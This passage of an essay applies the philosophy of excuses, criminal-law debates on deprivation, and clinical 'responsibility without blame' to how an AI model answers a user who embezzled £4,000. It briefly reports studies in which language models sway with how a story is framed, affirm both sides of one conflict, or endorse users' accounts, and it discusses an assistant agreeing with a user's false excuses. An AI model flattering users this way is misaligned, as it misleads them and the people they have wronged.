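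A test of character can also make people too harsh. *Situating guilt* (Coppola, 2025), a proposal for reforming the criminal law, describes the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their personalities and to underrate their situations. Psychologists call this the fundamental attribution error.

On Sliwa's own account, when we see someone do wrong, we can normally infer that they lacked a morally adequate "present-directed intention", meaning a decent plan guiding what they were doing at that moment. An excuse blocks this inference by tracing the wrong to something else, such as ignorance, clumsiness or a failure of will.

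She chooses intentions because they control action in a way that desires don't. If you see me out running, you can infer that I don't intend to be at my desk at that moment, though I may badly want to be. In the same way, the student may have wanted to be honest, but she can't have intended to be while she cheated.

Suppose Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea with every reason to believe it is sugar. He has an excuse, because he intends only to sweeten the tea. But he has no excuse if he took the packet from the bathroom closet without checking the label, because his ignorance then reflects a lack of intention to take care. Some moral mistakes can also excuse. An overworked emergency doctor who gives slightly too much weight to survival and too little to quality of life may have an excuse, because she is still trying to do what is best for her patient. She would not have that excuse if she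 chose the same treatment to run up the bill.

In cases of exhaustion, fear and provocation, Sliwa distinguishes losing self-control from being weak-willed. Someone who loses self-control keeps her good intention but can't act on it, while someone weak-willed gives the intention up when she shouldn't. Austin imagined helping himself to two portions of ice cream at High Table without snatching at them, to show that people often succumb to temptation without losing self-control, calmly and "even with finesse". Sliwa thinks only the loss of self-control excuses, and only if the person didn't bring it on herself through recklessness or neglect.

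She quotes Richard Holton and Stephen Shute on how to tell the two apart. A person who has lost control tends to stop caring about her own long-term welfare, so a man who puts on gloves before he picks up the hammer has not lost control. A false entry in the accounts similarly suggests that the person who made it was still protecting herself.

Sliwa's account handles the examples better than the other two, but it has gaps. On her view, a threat excuses only through its effect on the person's reasoning or self-control. If I calmly decide to steal your wallet because someone has threatened my child, I have no excuse, though she thinks the theft was plausibly justified. Suppose two parents each pay a blackmailer when they should have called the police, one in a panic and the other calmly. Her account excuses only the parent who panicked, and it is hard to see why staying calm should deprive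 the other of an excuse. The legal test of duress avoids this result because it depends on whether a person of reasonable firmness could have resisted.

The other gap concerns people who are worn down but never lose self-control. Sliwa thinks self-control erodes gradually and then fails all at once, so a bookkeeper who came close to losing it but didn't gets no excuse. That seems right, but she seems less to blame than a well-rested thief. *Rotten Social Background* (Delgado, 1985) quotes the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart on mitigation for people in her position, for whom keeping the law is "a matter of special difficulty" compared with normal people in normal situations. So the assessment view needs an account of mitigation as well as a theory of excuses.

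### What an excuse leaves behind

Most philosophers think that a person with an excuse is not responsible for what she did. Sliwa argues that an excuse only changes how the person is responsible. Her evidence is that some feelings are still fitting after an excuse, and that duties to explain, apologise or make amends remain. She calls these feelings and duties moral residue.

Suppose your housemate accuses you of breaking her favourite mug. If someone else broke it, you owe her nothing, except perhaps some cheering up as a friend. If it slipped out of your soapy hands, you have an excuse, but you still owe her an apology and maybe a new mug. Sliwa says the two cases would be morally the same if excuses cancelled responsibility.

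One might reply that you owe the apology only because you caused the breakage. In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own and ought to feel something that a bystander need not. Sliwa points out that the driver's employer, who chose the route, and the company that built the lorry also helped cause the death. Nobody expects them to feel what the driver feels, because he killed the child and they didn't. This shows that he has a special relation to the death, beyond having helped cause it. It is less clear that "moral responsibility" is the right name for that relation, and someone could accept the duty to apologise without accepting the name.

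An assistant needs to assume only that the duty to put things right remains. If the bookkeeper honestly and reasonably believed the money was a bonus, the assistant can truthfully say "it wasn't your fault", but it can't truthfully add "you have nothing to put right".

In *The Grounds of Excuses* (*Philosophia*, 2023), van Loon takes the argument further. People are usually thought to be to blame if they did something morally objectionable and were responsible for it. A plea that the act wasn't objectionable is a justification, while a plea that the person wasn't responsible leaves nothing to excuse. Van Loon therefore argues that excuses undermine neither wrongness nor responsibility, and that no fact about the wrongdoer makes an excuse fitting. On this view, to excuse someone is simply to opt out of blaming her, and the choice belongs to whoever is entitled to blame her. In van Loon's example,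 Dana says something extremely cutting to her sibling Erin, who thinks blame is counterproductive and so excuses her.

The argument assumes that a person's intentions are part of what makes her act objectionable. Van Loon accepts this, and so considers the lorry driver partly justified. That is hard to accept, because the driver's carefulness changes what we think of him but doesn't make killing the child any more permissible.

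The view also allows odd excuses. If Gabe deliberately kicks Helena in the shin, she may excuse him because they both support the Lakers. Van Loon accepts that this is Helena's choice and that the view blurs the line between excusing and forgiving. The witness whom the police intimidated is a harder case for the view. If the person she harmed ignored the pressure she was under and blamed her as if she had lied for money, he would be treating her unfairly, not just declining to do her a favour.

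Van Loon is right, though, that some of this is for the injured person to decide. An assistant can tell the bookkeeper whether she has an excuse, but only her employer can decide whether to let the matter go.

### Hardship as the hard case

The sleepless bookkeeper was also behind on her rent, and lawyers have argued for fifty years about whether poverty can excuse a crime. The argument began with *United States v. Alexander*, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1973. According to Delgado, a marine used a racist insult in a tavern, and one of the defendants shot him dead. The defendant had grown up poor in Watts, Los Angeles, after his father left, and had learned to fear and hate white people. A psychiatrist testified that a "rotten social background" had impaired his control over his behaviour, but would not call him insane. The trial judge told the jury to disregard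 the evidence about his background, and the defendant received twenty years to life.

Judge David Bazelon, dissenting in part, thought the jury should have been free to consider it. He later argued that a court may punish someone only if the defendant's mental and behavioural controls were intact and society's own conduct towards him entitles it to condemn him. The law professor Stephen Morse replied that every environment makes some choices easy and others hard, but that adversity rarely removes the power to choose. He added that treating a person who has freely broken the law as less than autonomous demeans him.

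Delgado mostly sided with Bazelon and sketched four possible defences. The first three cover reflexive violence after prolonged stress, people who never had a realistic chance to absorb the majority's norms, and a lasting loss of control comparable to insanity. Under the fourth, a jury would divide the fault between the defendant and society, so that if society bore forty per cent, a ten-year sentence would become six. With some ambivalence, Delgado rejected the idea that deprivation could justify a crime, partly because the offender still has a duty to the victim. But he thought deprivation should reduce the sentence even where no defence applied.

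No court or legislature has ever recognised a deprived background as a defence, according to Lambert (2018), in *A Way Out of the "Rotten Social Background" Stalemate*. Morse (2011), in *Severe Environmental Deprivation (aka RSB)*, calls deprivation a tragedy but argues that it should not in itself excuse or mitigate wrongdoing.

The words "in itself" matter because Morse does want the law to recognise partial responsibility. Johnston and Leahey report in *Psychosis, Heat of Passion, and Diminished Responsibility* that most jurisdictions now have only one partial excuse, killing in the heat of passion. Lambert describes Morse's alternative, a verdict of "guilty but partially responsible" that would be available for any crime. A defendant would have to show that, through no fault of her own, her capacity to reason was impaired at the time or she faced a hard choice. Legislatures would set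 the sentence reductions, which would be smaller for graver crimes.

Poverty could lead to such a plea, but the jury would judge the impairment, not the poverty. Kennefick (2025), in *Diminished Responsibility*, quotes Morse's comparison of a child with a deluded man who kills in what he believes is self-defence. Their limitations have different causes, but both lack the full capacity for rationality.

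Delgado and Morse therefore disagree less about the bookkeeper than it may seem. Both would want to know how the arrears affected her. Lambert suggests one answer from work by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir, who hold that people short of money "tunnel" on the next urgent payment, which leaves them less capacity for planning and controlling impulses. Even if this is true of poor people in general, it doesn't show that this woman's judgement was impaired on the afternoon she moved the money.

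Coppola argues instead that many people in chronic hardship reason perfectly well but must choose from a bad set of options. One of Coppola's examples, a woman who commits fraud to cope with her partner's financial abuse, is close to the bookkeeper's case. Coppola would give her a partial excuse if the hardship was long-lasting, demonstrably influenced what she did, and unfairly reduced her opportunity to do otherwise. Whether help was available would bear on the last condition.

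In *Bounded Causal Theory*, Kennefick (2025) tries to answer a standard objection to all such proposals, which is that most people in the same circumstances commit no crime. This is good evidence that hardship doesn't force anyone to steal, but it doesn't show that honesty is no harder for a person in arrears than for anyone else. Someone who pleads mitigation claims only that it is harder.

Parts of the legal debate are of little use to an assistant. It doesn't hand down sentences, so it has no use for a forty per cent reduction. Bazelon's condition about society concerns standing to blame, which is a person's entitlement to blame someone else. The bookkeeper still has her employer's £4,000, even if he has underpaid her for years and may be badly placed to lecture her about honesty.

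### Four questions for weighing a plea

An assistant can apply most of this theory by considering whether the act was wrong, what the user knew, what choice she had, and what she is still responsible for. It can often answer these questions from what she has already written, and it should ask her only when the answer would change its reply.

The sleepless bookkeeper's transfer was wrong, since nobody had agreed to it and it protected no one. She knew whose money it was, so she can't plead ignorance. Her plea has force only on the third question, and how much depends on when the rent was due, whether she had asked for an advance on her wages, and how much she owed. If the arrears came to £1,500, they explain less than half of what she took.

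It also matters whether she lost control or made a decision. The transfer took so many steps that she seems to have given up her intention to be honest, not just lost control. So her state mitigates the transfer, but it mitigates the weeks of silence afterwards much less, unless it lasted throughout. She still has to return the money, tell her employer and apologise. An assistant might say: "You were exhausted and frightened about the rent, and that made this much harder to resist. It was still your decision. He doesn't know yet, and I think that's the part you can change now."

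The assistant should start differently with the threatened bookkeeper, by asking whether her child is safe now before it weighs her plea. The first question is hard to answer in her case, because it depends on whether she had a safer way out than paying. The second question covers whether she believed the threat and had reason to. If the man was bluffing and she couldn't have known, that doesn't count against her.

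On the third, the assistant could ask whether she had time to call anyone and what she thought would happen if she did. Even if she could have gone to the police, few parents would find it easy to blame her, whether she panicked or stayed calm. So the assistant should follow the legal test on this point rather than Sliwa's.

There is less to answer for than in the other case, but her employer is missing £4,000 and might suspect a colleague. The assistant could tell her that most parents would have been terrified into paying, that she has little to blame herself for, and that her employer and the police need to know what happened.

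### Whether this is moralising, and whether the assistant will get it wrong

Someone who asks for help understanding herself may not want her conduct judged, least of all by software. This objection is fair against many replies. The bookkeeper has already said that she took the money, so she would learn nothing from a paragraph on why stealing is wrong, and it might well end the conversation.

But the assessment view requires only that the assistant be accurate about fault when it comes up, which often takes a sentence rather than a paragraph. If a user forgot a birthday, the assistant doesn't need to weigh her fault. It has most reason to speak when the user's account is mistaken, because she claims an excuse she doesn't have or overlooks one she does.

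The form of the reply should also depend on what she asked for. If she asked why she did it, most of the answer should explain why, but it should still include her decision to do it. If she wants help with a letter to her employer, the assistant can build its assessment into the draft, and she may never notice that it made one. The letter should say "I moved the money", not "the money was moved during a difficult period".

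Some users will hear even one such sentence as a lecture. Experiments would have to test whether it makes them less willing to put things right and whether siding with them does more harm.

An assistant may also misjudge excuses because it usually deals with strangers and hears only their side. Sliwa says we judge excuses better when we know the person well. We may forgive a partner's snide remark in the car because we know heavy traffic stresses her. We may reject overwork as an excuse from a colleague who thrives on five deadlines at once, though we would accept it from a stranger.

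Better information would not remove the difficulty. Kennefick cites an English judge, Lord Parker, who held that science cannot prove whether a man was unable to resist an impulse or simply failed to. People can also agree on the facts but disagree about blame. In *R. v. Golds*, an English case Kennefick also describes, no one contested the psychiatric evidence that the defendant was having a psychotic episode, but the jury still convicted him of murder.

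An assistant can deal with part of this by making its assessment conditional. "If you had stopped thinking clearly by then, that counts for a lot. If you had been planning it since the morning, it counts for much less." The bookkeeper knows which of these is true, or is at least better placed to find out, so she can apply the one that fits. If she lies about the facts, the assessment may still be accurate for the situation she describes, but it won't apply to what she did.

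Conditional wording can be evasive, though. She has said that she took money she knew wasn't hers, so saying "if what you did was wrong" would avoid the issue. The assistant should use "if" only for what it doesn't know, such as how the threat was made or how she came to believe in the bonus. Where the facts are clear but reasonable people would weigh them differently, the assistant can say so and give its own view as one of several.

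Some of the assistant's mistakes will also be worse than others. Telling a mother who paid under threat that she should have refused would be cruel if the assistant had misunderstood the threat, and she might not come back to correct it. So when a plea could be strong but the user has explained only part of it, the assistant should ask for the rest before rejecting it.

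## The view that an assistant should help without blaming

An assistant could assess the bookkeeper's plea accurately and still make her less likely to repay the money, if all she takes from the answer is that she is a bad person. People who hold the no-blame view worry about this because they think people change when others treat them as able to choose and do not condemn them for choosing badly. In their view, an assistant should treat the bookkeeper as responsible for the £4,000 and help her put it right, without blaming her.

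The idea of helping without blaming comes from clinics for people who harm themselves or others. The philosopher Hanna Pickard describes it from experience in *Responsibility without Blame for Addiction* (2017). Her first clinical job was in a therapeutic community for people with personality disorder, where patients and staff share decisions about treatment and cook, clean and garden together.

### How a therapeutic community holds people responsible

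The staff did not accept self-harm or harm to others, and members had to answer to the community for both. But the staff were compassionate and did not blame members, even though they accepted that members had a choice. At first Pickard could not see how this was conceptually possible. If addiction is a disease that compels people to take drugs, addicts are not responsible and nobody should blame them. If they choose to take drugs, they are responsible, and blame seems to follow.

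Pickard calls conditions such as anorexia and addiction disorders of agency, because their core symptoms include things that people do or fail to do. To recover, someone with anorexia has to eat, and an addict has to stop taking drugs. People try to change only what they believe they can change, so a clinician who tells patients they can't help what they do gives them a reason not to try.

She also thinks most addicts have some control. In laboratory experiments they often choose money over drugs, and small prizes for clean urine samples help some stay abstinent. Most stop without treatment in their late twenties or early thirties, as they take on jobs and children. Pickard accepts that control comes in degrees and that people from deprived backgrounds often have fewer good choices, but she insists that having less control is different from having none.

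The community can be demanding. Members hear directly how their behaviour affects other people. If they carry on, they may lose privileges or have to leave the group for a time, usually after a warning and with their agreement. They also discuss why they lapsed and plan what to do next time. On the website of her training project, Pickard describes the aim as supporting responsibility "without falling into either rescue or blame". An assistant would be rescuing the bookkeeper if it told her that her father made her do it.

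### Responsibility, blameworthiness and affective blame

Lacey and Pickard (2012), in *From the Consulting Room to the Court Room*, distinguish responsibility, blameworthiness and affective blame, which people often confuse. A person is responsible for an act if she knew what she was doing and had a choice and enough control over the act. She is blameworthy if she was responsible for a wrong or a harm and has no justification or excuse. Affective blame is other people's hostile reaction to her, such as anger, resentment or contempt, and whatever they do out of those feelings.

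Responsibility and blameworthiness are facts about the wrongdoer, whereas affective blame is a response that other people can decide to withhold. We can judge that someone in the distant past was blameworthy without feeling angry. Lacey and Pickard call this judgement detached blame and say clinicians make it routinely.

Lacey and Pickard disagree with a common reading of Strawson, according to which a clinician could hardly hold a patient responsible without being prone to resentment. They reply that responsibility depends on the person's agency, not on anyone's reaction to it. The clinician also isn't taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude, because she expects the patient to answer for their actions.

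It is less clear how much criticism the approach allows. Lacey and Pickard list disapproval among the hostile attitudes, but they also say that clinicians may challenge and reprove what a patient did. It is hard to reprove something without disapproving of it. They probably mean that clinicians may disapprove of the conduct but must not turn against the patient. If so, an assistant may tell the bookkeeper that taking the money was wrong, as long as it doesn't treat her with contempt.

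This makes the no-blame view more like the assessment view than their names suggest. They differ mainly over when to raise the question of fault. On the assessment view, an assistant should correct a user who claims an excuse she doesn't have, whereas on the no-blame view, the assistant has a reason to correct her only if that would help her act better, so it may leave a harmless excuse uncorrected.

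Even if an assistant has no anger to restrain, the bookkeeper may perceive affective blame in its reply. She sees only its words, and she may find contempt in a sentence that another user would think neutral. Lacey and Pickard recognise that patients sometimes feel blamed even when the clinician believes she has not blamed them. Clinicians then acknowledge the patient's experience, reconsider their own behaviour and try to agree with the patient on what happened. An assistant could do much the same if the bookkeeper wrote back, "So you think I'm a criminal."

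### From the clinic to the courts

Lacey and Pickard think criminal justice has suffered from confusing responsibility with hostility. After the Second World War, reformers in Britain and the United States tended to treat crime as a symptom of a disorder. Judges gave indeterminate sentences, and officials released offenders when experts considered them cured. Critics objected that this ignored offenders' capacity to choose, and revived the idea that punishment should match what the offender deserves. Sentences in both countries then became harsher, though Lacey and Pickard do not claim that this idea was the cause.

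Their proposal would not change the grounds for conviction. Courts would still impose serious consequences in proportion to blameworthiness, but without trying to stigmatise or degrade the offender. A terrible childhood would not remove responsibility, but knowing about it would make it harder to stay hostile, as it does with Robert Harris.

In a later article, *To Blame or to Forgive*, Lacey and Pickard (2015) argue that punishment should also try to repair the damage. A court could explain to offenders how much harm they did, then ask what they think would put it right, within the usual sentencing guidelines. Lacey and Pickard cite experiments by Petersen and colleagues in the United States and Denmark. Subjects wanted a stronger response to worse crimes, but their preference for retaliation or repair depended instead on how valuable the offender seemed as a future member of the community.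 They leaned towards repair for first-time offenders and for those who showed remorse. The results suggest that wanting repair is as natural as wanting revenge, although they don't show that repair prevents more crime.

### Whether condemnation backfires

Lacey and Pickard acknowledge that they knew of no studies showing that blame harms treatment, even though this harm is supposed to be the reason clinicians avoid it. Some research suggested that compassion helps patients, but the claim that blame drives them away or leads them to relapse was a plausible guess that nobody had tested independently.

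The closest evidence concerns guilt and shame. In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) studied 476 inmates at a county jail outside Washington, D.C. They distinguish guilt, the thought that "I did a bad thing", from shame, the thought that "I am a bad person" (quoted in Pacific Standard's *Can Shame Predict Whether a Released Felon Will Reoffend*). Soon after the inmates arrived, the researchers measured how prone each was to guilt, shame and blaming others. A year after the inmates' release, the researchers interviewed 332 of them about arrests and undetected crimes, and obtained official arrest records for 446.

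Inmates who were more prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend in the first year after release. Proneness to shame made no clear difference overall, apparently because it had two opposite effects. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame other people, and those who blamed others reoffended more. When Tangney and colleagues controlled for this blaming, proneness to shame was associated with less reoffending. The wish to hide seemed to account for most of this link. The researchers suggest that some ashamed people may withdraw from bad company, or use the time alone to think about what another arrest would feel like.

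The results support talking to the bookkeeper about what she did rather than what kind of person she is, because she can repay £4,000 but it is much less clear what she could do about being "a thief". However, Tangney and colleagues measured general tendencies and did not compare inmates who had been condemned with inmates who had been treated kindly. Their findings also suggest that an assistant can't avoid blame simply by agreeing with the user's excuses without risking harm. If it tells the bookkeeper that the theft was her father's fault, it encourages her to blame others, a habit that was associated with more reoffending.

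Other researchers doubt parts of this account. *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt* suggests that an ashamed person's anger is an immediate reaction to a blow to her self-esteem, not an attempt to escape responsibility. If so, arguing her out of her excuses might do little about the anger. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* notes that Tangney and Stuewig themselves thought some shame was better than none among offenders, because it offers some hope of reintegrating them, and asks why this should be true only of offenders. An assistant should at least hesitate before trying to talk a user out of all her shame.

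### The dispute over offenders' excuses

Criminologists have long suspected that excuses help people to offend. In *Techniques of Neutralization*, Sykes and Matza (1957) observed that many young delinquents feel guilty, admire honest people and regard some victims as off limits, so they seem to accept the rules they break. Sykes and Matza proposed that these delinquents make exceptions for themselves by stretching defences the law already recognises. For example, the law excuses a genuine accident, and the delinquent extends the same leniency to anything he blames on a bad childhood.

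| Technique | Example from Sykes and Matza | What the bookkeeper might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Denying responsibility | Unloving parents or bad companions | "I'm like this because of my father" |
| Denying the injury | A car thief was only "borrowing" the car | "The firm will never miss it" |
| Denying the victim | The shop owner was a crook | "He has underpaid me for years" |
| Condemning the condemners | The police are corrupt | "The managers all fiddle their expenses" |
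| Appealing to higher loyalties | You must always help a friend | "I did it for my children" |

Any of the bookkeeper's remarks could be true. Sykes and Matza were concerned with how an excuse deflects blame, not whether it was sound. They thought such excuses often come before the offence and make it possible, although they called the research at the time scattered. They mention in a footnote that many delinquents know a surprising amount of sociology and psychology and readily cite their poor environment. An assistant can supply that kind of explanation to anyone who asks. It would come too late to cause the bookkeeper's first transfer, but it might make a second one easier.

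Maruna and Mann (2006), in *Fundamental Attribution Error*, think professionals worry too much about offenders' excuses. Treatment programmes often try to eliminate them, and officials give great weight to whether an offender "takes responsibility". But people outside prison make excuses all the time, and others usually see this as normal and even healthy. Crimes also often have external causes, so an offender who mentions drink or debt may be right. Maruna and Mann would treat such an excuse as a clue to what could lead to another offence. They want therapists to spend less time on particular excuses and more on the offender's underlying beliefs about himself and the world.

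Maruna's own research suggests that some excuses may help. As Lacey and Pickard describe it, he studied persistent offenders who had given up crime and found that they tended to tell "redemption scripts", stories in which bad influences led a basically good person astray and he found his way back through his own effort and other people's help. The ex-offenders did not deny responsibility for their crimes, but they made substantial excuses for them. They were much more emphatic about being in control of their present and future. Lacey and Pickard fear that if we demand a confession without any excuses, offenders will conclude that they are bad to the core and that trying is pointless. That seems possible, but people may also tell a hopeful story because they have already stopped offending.

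Later results are mixed. Piper (2017), in *Justifying Oneself*, reports a 2015 study by Wegner and colleagues, which found that people who had committed sexual aggression were more likely to be aggressive again within a year if they justified themselves more. He also cites Shalvi and colleagues, who argued in 2015 that people who justify a deliberate wrong, before or after it, can keep doing wrong while feeling moral. Langton, Barbaree and colleagues, in *Denial and minimization among sexual offenders*, followed 436 sex offenders for an average of more than five years. After they accounted for psychopathic traits and whether the men had completed treatment, denying or playing down the offence did not predict sexual reoffending in the group as a whole. Nunes, Hanson and colleagues (2007), in *Denial Predicts Recidivism for Some Sexual Offenders*, found a link between denial and reoffending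 in part of their sample.

These are studies of sexual offenders, and it would be rash to assume that a bookkeeper who stole once is like them. The studies also measure different things. A man who denies an offence may be too ashamed to admit it, while a man who says that his victim deserved it has given himself permission to do it again. This difference might explain some of the disagreement between the studies, and an assistant could use it. If the bookkeeper says "He owed me the money", that would also justify another transfer the next time her boss is unpleasant. "He made me feel the way my father did" does not justify the theft, and it helps her recognise when she needs to be careful.

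### The bookkeeper who blames her father

Suppose she tells a clinician that she took the money because her boss belittles her the way her father did. A clinician who follows Pickard's approach would be interested, and would probably ask what happened that afternoon, whether she had felt the same urge before, and what she could do instead next time. But the clinician would not accept that her father had made the decision for her.

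She would still have to repay the £4,000. Members of the therapeutic community face the consequences of what they do even when everyone understands why they did it, and the other obvious consequence here is telling her employer. An assistant could say, "I can see why his remarks hurt so much, and that's worth remembering, because he'll probably make more. You still decided to take the money, though. How soon could you pay it back, and when could you tell him?"

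On the assessment view, the assistant would add that her resentment of her father doesn't make her any less to blame. On the no-blame view, it would say this only if she were using her father as a reason not to repay. Now suppose she has returned the money and confessed, and a year later she tells the assistant that she would never have stolen it if her father had been kinder. She is probably exaggerating. Maruna and Mann's argument suggests not challenging this if she is confident that she won't steal again. The assistant shouldn't say it agrees, but it doesn't need to dispute the claim.

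### What a clinician has and an assistant lacks

The therapeutic community depends on what Pickard calls "genuine and sustained" relationships. Members spend so much time together that somebody notices when one of them breaks a promise. An assistant may never hear from the bookkeeper again. It has no privileges to withdraw if she keeps the money, and usually no treatment plan. It can easily copy a clinician's warmth, but without the firm demands that accompany that warmth in the clinic, the user may get only sympathy.

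The bookkeeper isn't a patient, either. Members of the community have usually agreed to its rules and have long-standing problems to overcome, whereas she has asked one question about one theft. A method that helps people with personality disorder may have little to offer her, or she may find it patronising.

Defenders of the view can answer that some effective therapies impose no penalties. In motivational interviewing, as Lacey and Pickard describe it, the clinician shows empathy, avoids confronting the patient and encourages her to notice the unwanted results of her behavior. An assistant can do this in one conversation, for instance by asking the bookkeeper what will happen if an auditor finds the false entry before she confesses. It can also help her arrange for someone else to hold her to account, such as a friend who checks that she has told her employer by a date she has set.

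Telling a model to act as a clinician seems to make it less agreeable. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 endorsed users' accounts of events less when told to be a licensed therapist than when told to be a close friend. But they studied only its first reply to each user, and much of a therapist's work is following up. So the answer to the objection is only partly convincing. An assistant can borrow some of a clinician's methods, but they may not work as well without a clinician's relationship with the patient.

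### The employer's place in the conversation

A clinician's main duty is to the patient. Lacey and Pickard say that courts could never fully adopt this priority, because they also have duties to victims and the public. An assistant is there to help its user, but her employer has lost £4,000 and has no part in the conversation. If she and the assistant talk only about her father, her stress and her recovery, she could come away understanding herself much better while her employer suspects a colleague. Sykes and Matza thought that people who steal find it easier to ignore a victim who is absent or abstract, and such a conversation would keep the employer abstract.

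An assistant can hold the no-blame view and still bring him up. Lacey and Pickard want courts to tell offenders plainly what harm they have done, partly because some offenders don't know and others can't bear to think about it. They cite studies suggesting that hearing about the damage can be one of the most meaningful parts of restorative justice for offenders, who often meet their victims in the process. An assistant could ask the bookkeeper who else had access to the account and whom her employer is likely to suspect. It can ask without hostility, and the answer may give her a better reason to confess soon than a reproach would.

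That brings his loss into the conversation, but he may also be angry. Lacey and Pickard allow that blame can be appropriate from a victim even when it would be inappropriate from the victim's lawyer. An assistant can likewise decline to blame the bookkeeper without implying that her employer should do the same. If it has been gentle with her, it should warn her that he may not be, and that he is entitled to be angry.

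## The view that an assistant should not give a verdict

Everything an assistant knows about the bookkeeper's employer comes from the bookkeeper. He may have promised her a bonus, or he may already have noticed the missing £4,000 and begun to suspect somebody else. People who hold the no-verdict view think an assistant in this position should help her think through what she did and leave the question of fault to her and the people she answers to.

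The view asks for more restraint than the no-blame view, because a no-verdict assistant would not even say that taking the money was wrong. There are four independent arguments for holding back, so someone could reject three of them and still hold the view.

### Hearing only one side

In *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, Ayad and Mitra (2026) imagine a man called Jason who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party. His sister-in-law called it disrespectful, they had a fight, and he asks a chatbot to settle the matter. The chatbot can't ask her whether he had promised to dress up or had turned up like this before. Jason's account could mislead even if he isn't lying, because he may have forgotten such a promise or never thought it important.

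Ayad and Mitra had GPT 4.1 Mini write 690 requests for a verdict on low-stakes quarrels like this one, then gave them to four models. None refused outright. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while the other three more often commented on the situation without saying who was wrong. Some answers also included guesses about what the absent person had felt or intended. All four models are old, and the researchers left out crimes, so we can't tell from these figures how a current assistant would answer the bookkeeper.

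The way someone tells a story can change an assistant's verdict even when the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Shifting a post's point of view changed how models assigned blame, although it added no moral evidence. Changing how the researchers asked for the judgement, for instance by requesting the verdict before the explanation, had a larger effect. If the employer described the same £4,000 to an assistant, he might get a different answer, especially as models sometimes affirm both sides of one conflict.

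*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) explains that members of the Reddit forum can reply "INFO", short for "Not Enough Info", when a post leaves out details that would determine the judgement. Missing details are only a reason to delay the verdict, though, and an assistant can ask for them.

The conditional judgements that the assessment view recommends also help, but they work less well when neither the user nor the assistant thinks to raise a relevant fact. Perhaps the employer lent the bookkeeper £2,000 in the spring and told her to come to him if she fell behind again. The assistant's conditions would not cover that unless it had first asked how he had treated her in the past.

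Still, the bookkeeper's case is easier than Jason's. People tend to tell stories in their own favour, so an assistant should be more careful with "he has underpaid me for years" than with "I moved the money". It can usually rely on the admission, though a very anxious user may confess to more than she did. Hearing only her side mostly gives an assistant reason to be cautious about her excuses and her employer's faults. It gives much less reason to doubt that the transfer was wrong, if she says she knew the money wasn't hers.

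### Who is entitled to blame her

Someone who knows all the facts about an act may still lack the standing to condemn it. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) starts with a radio interview in which Israel's ambassador to Britain said that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting civilians. Cohen distinguished whether a condemnation of such attacks is true from who is in a position to make it. He thought critics could lose their standing if they had done something similar or shared responsibility for the act itself. On the standard accounts that Yaure discusses in *Why Does Possessing Standing to Blame Matter?*, it also matters whether the critic has any stake in the wrong, because a critic without one is meddling.

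A model that blames a user for stealing from an employer is hard to accuse of hypocrisy, because it has never had an employer. Fritz and Miller (2019) argue that a hypocrite is ready to blame others for things he would excuse in himself. He thereby denies that people are moral equals, and this equality is what gave him the right to blame anyone. A model that condemned the boss's temper but excused the same temper in the bookkeeper it was helping would show a similar partiality, though in the user's favor rather than its own.

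The developer is easier to accuse of hypocrisy than the assistant. If it had copied books without paying for them to train the model, the bookkeeper might well say that such a company shouldn't lecture her about taking things. Her objection would work only if the assistant's words count as the company's, and even then the £4,000 she took would not be hers.

Complicity seems a more realistic worry. Suppose she had complained to the same assistant about her pay a month earlier, and it had agreed that her boss owed her. If it now reproached her for taking what it had said she was owed, she could fairly answer that it had encouraged her. An assistant with a record of that conversation should admit its part and correct what it told her, or she may go on believing it.

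The bookkeeper asked the question, so an assistant that answers it is hardly meddling. But she can only invite comment on her own conduct. Her boss never asked anyone to assess how he treats his staff, and Jason's sister-in-law never asked anyone to judge her manners. The argument from standing is therefore a stronger objection to judging the absent person than to judging the user. It also matters what the user wanted. If the bookkeeper had only asked for help with a spreadsheet, an assistant that noticed the false entry could point it out, but a comment on her honesty would be harder to defend.

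Some philosophers think this way of talking is a mistake. In a 2013 critique, Macalester Bell argued that a blamer need not be free of hypocrisy or complicity, that the wrong need not be the blamer's business, and that the blamer and wrongdoer need not be contemporaries. Hypocrisy is a fault, but so are arrogance and pettiness, and few people think a petty critic loses the right to blame. Bell also pointed out that we can learn from corrupt critics. Fritz and Miller's appeal to equality is a reply to the first point, but it doesn't obviously answer the second, because the bookkeeper might learn something true about what she did even from another embezzler.

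In *Blame's Topography*, Reis-Dennis objects that the debate treats blame as a single thing, when it covers several emotions that work differently. The bookkeeper's employer, for example, can resent her theft, a colleague can be indignant about it, and her sister can be disappointed in her. It would be odd to expect all three to need the same licence.

Whichever side is right, the dispute is about blame, and a bystander can call an act wrong without blaming anyone. A passer-by can tell a driver that he has parked across an ambulance bay without claiming a right to reproach him. Yaure adds that arguing about a critic's standing can help people understand the wrong itself. If the bookkeeper objects that her conduct is none of the assistant's business, it could ask her whose business it is. She would probably name her employer and then have to consider why he doesn't know yet.

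### Whether a model can blame anyone

Asking whether an assistant has the standing to blame her assumes that it is able to blame her at all. Several recent papers give reasons to doubt that a language model can. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to something and recognise its actions as its own. Someone who promises to repay £4,000 understands what she has committed to, and can later admit that she failed to do it. A language model calculates how probable each possible next piece of text is, and the system then selects one, often partly at random. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the output less predictable but does not make the model its author.

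In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Fenoglio argues that making a commitment means holding a position among others who can challenge you, penalise you and stop taking your word. A model can't gain that position by becoming more capable, although Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) are more concerned about users, who may feel understood by an adviser when nobody is clearly responsible for the advice. If a friend persuades the bookkeeper to keep quiet and she loses her job over it, she can at least confront the friend.

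These papers are about whether a model can bear responsibility, so concluding that a model can't blame anyone takes a further argument. A supporter of the no-verdict view might say that when I blame you, I hold you to a demand that others can also make of me. If nobody can make that demand of a model, the model can't sincerely make it of the bookkeeper. This argument is plausible, at least for the kind of blame Strawson described.

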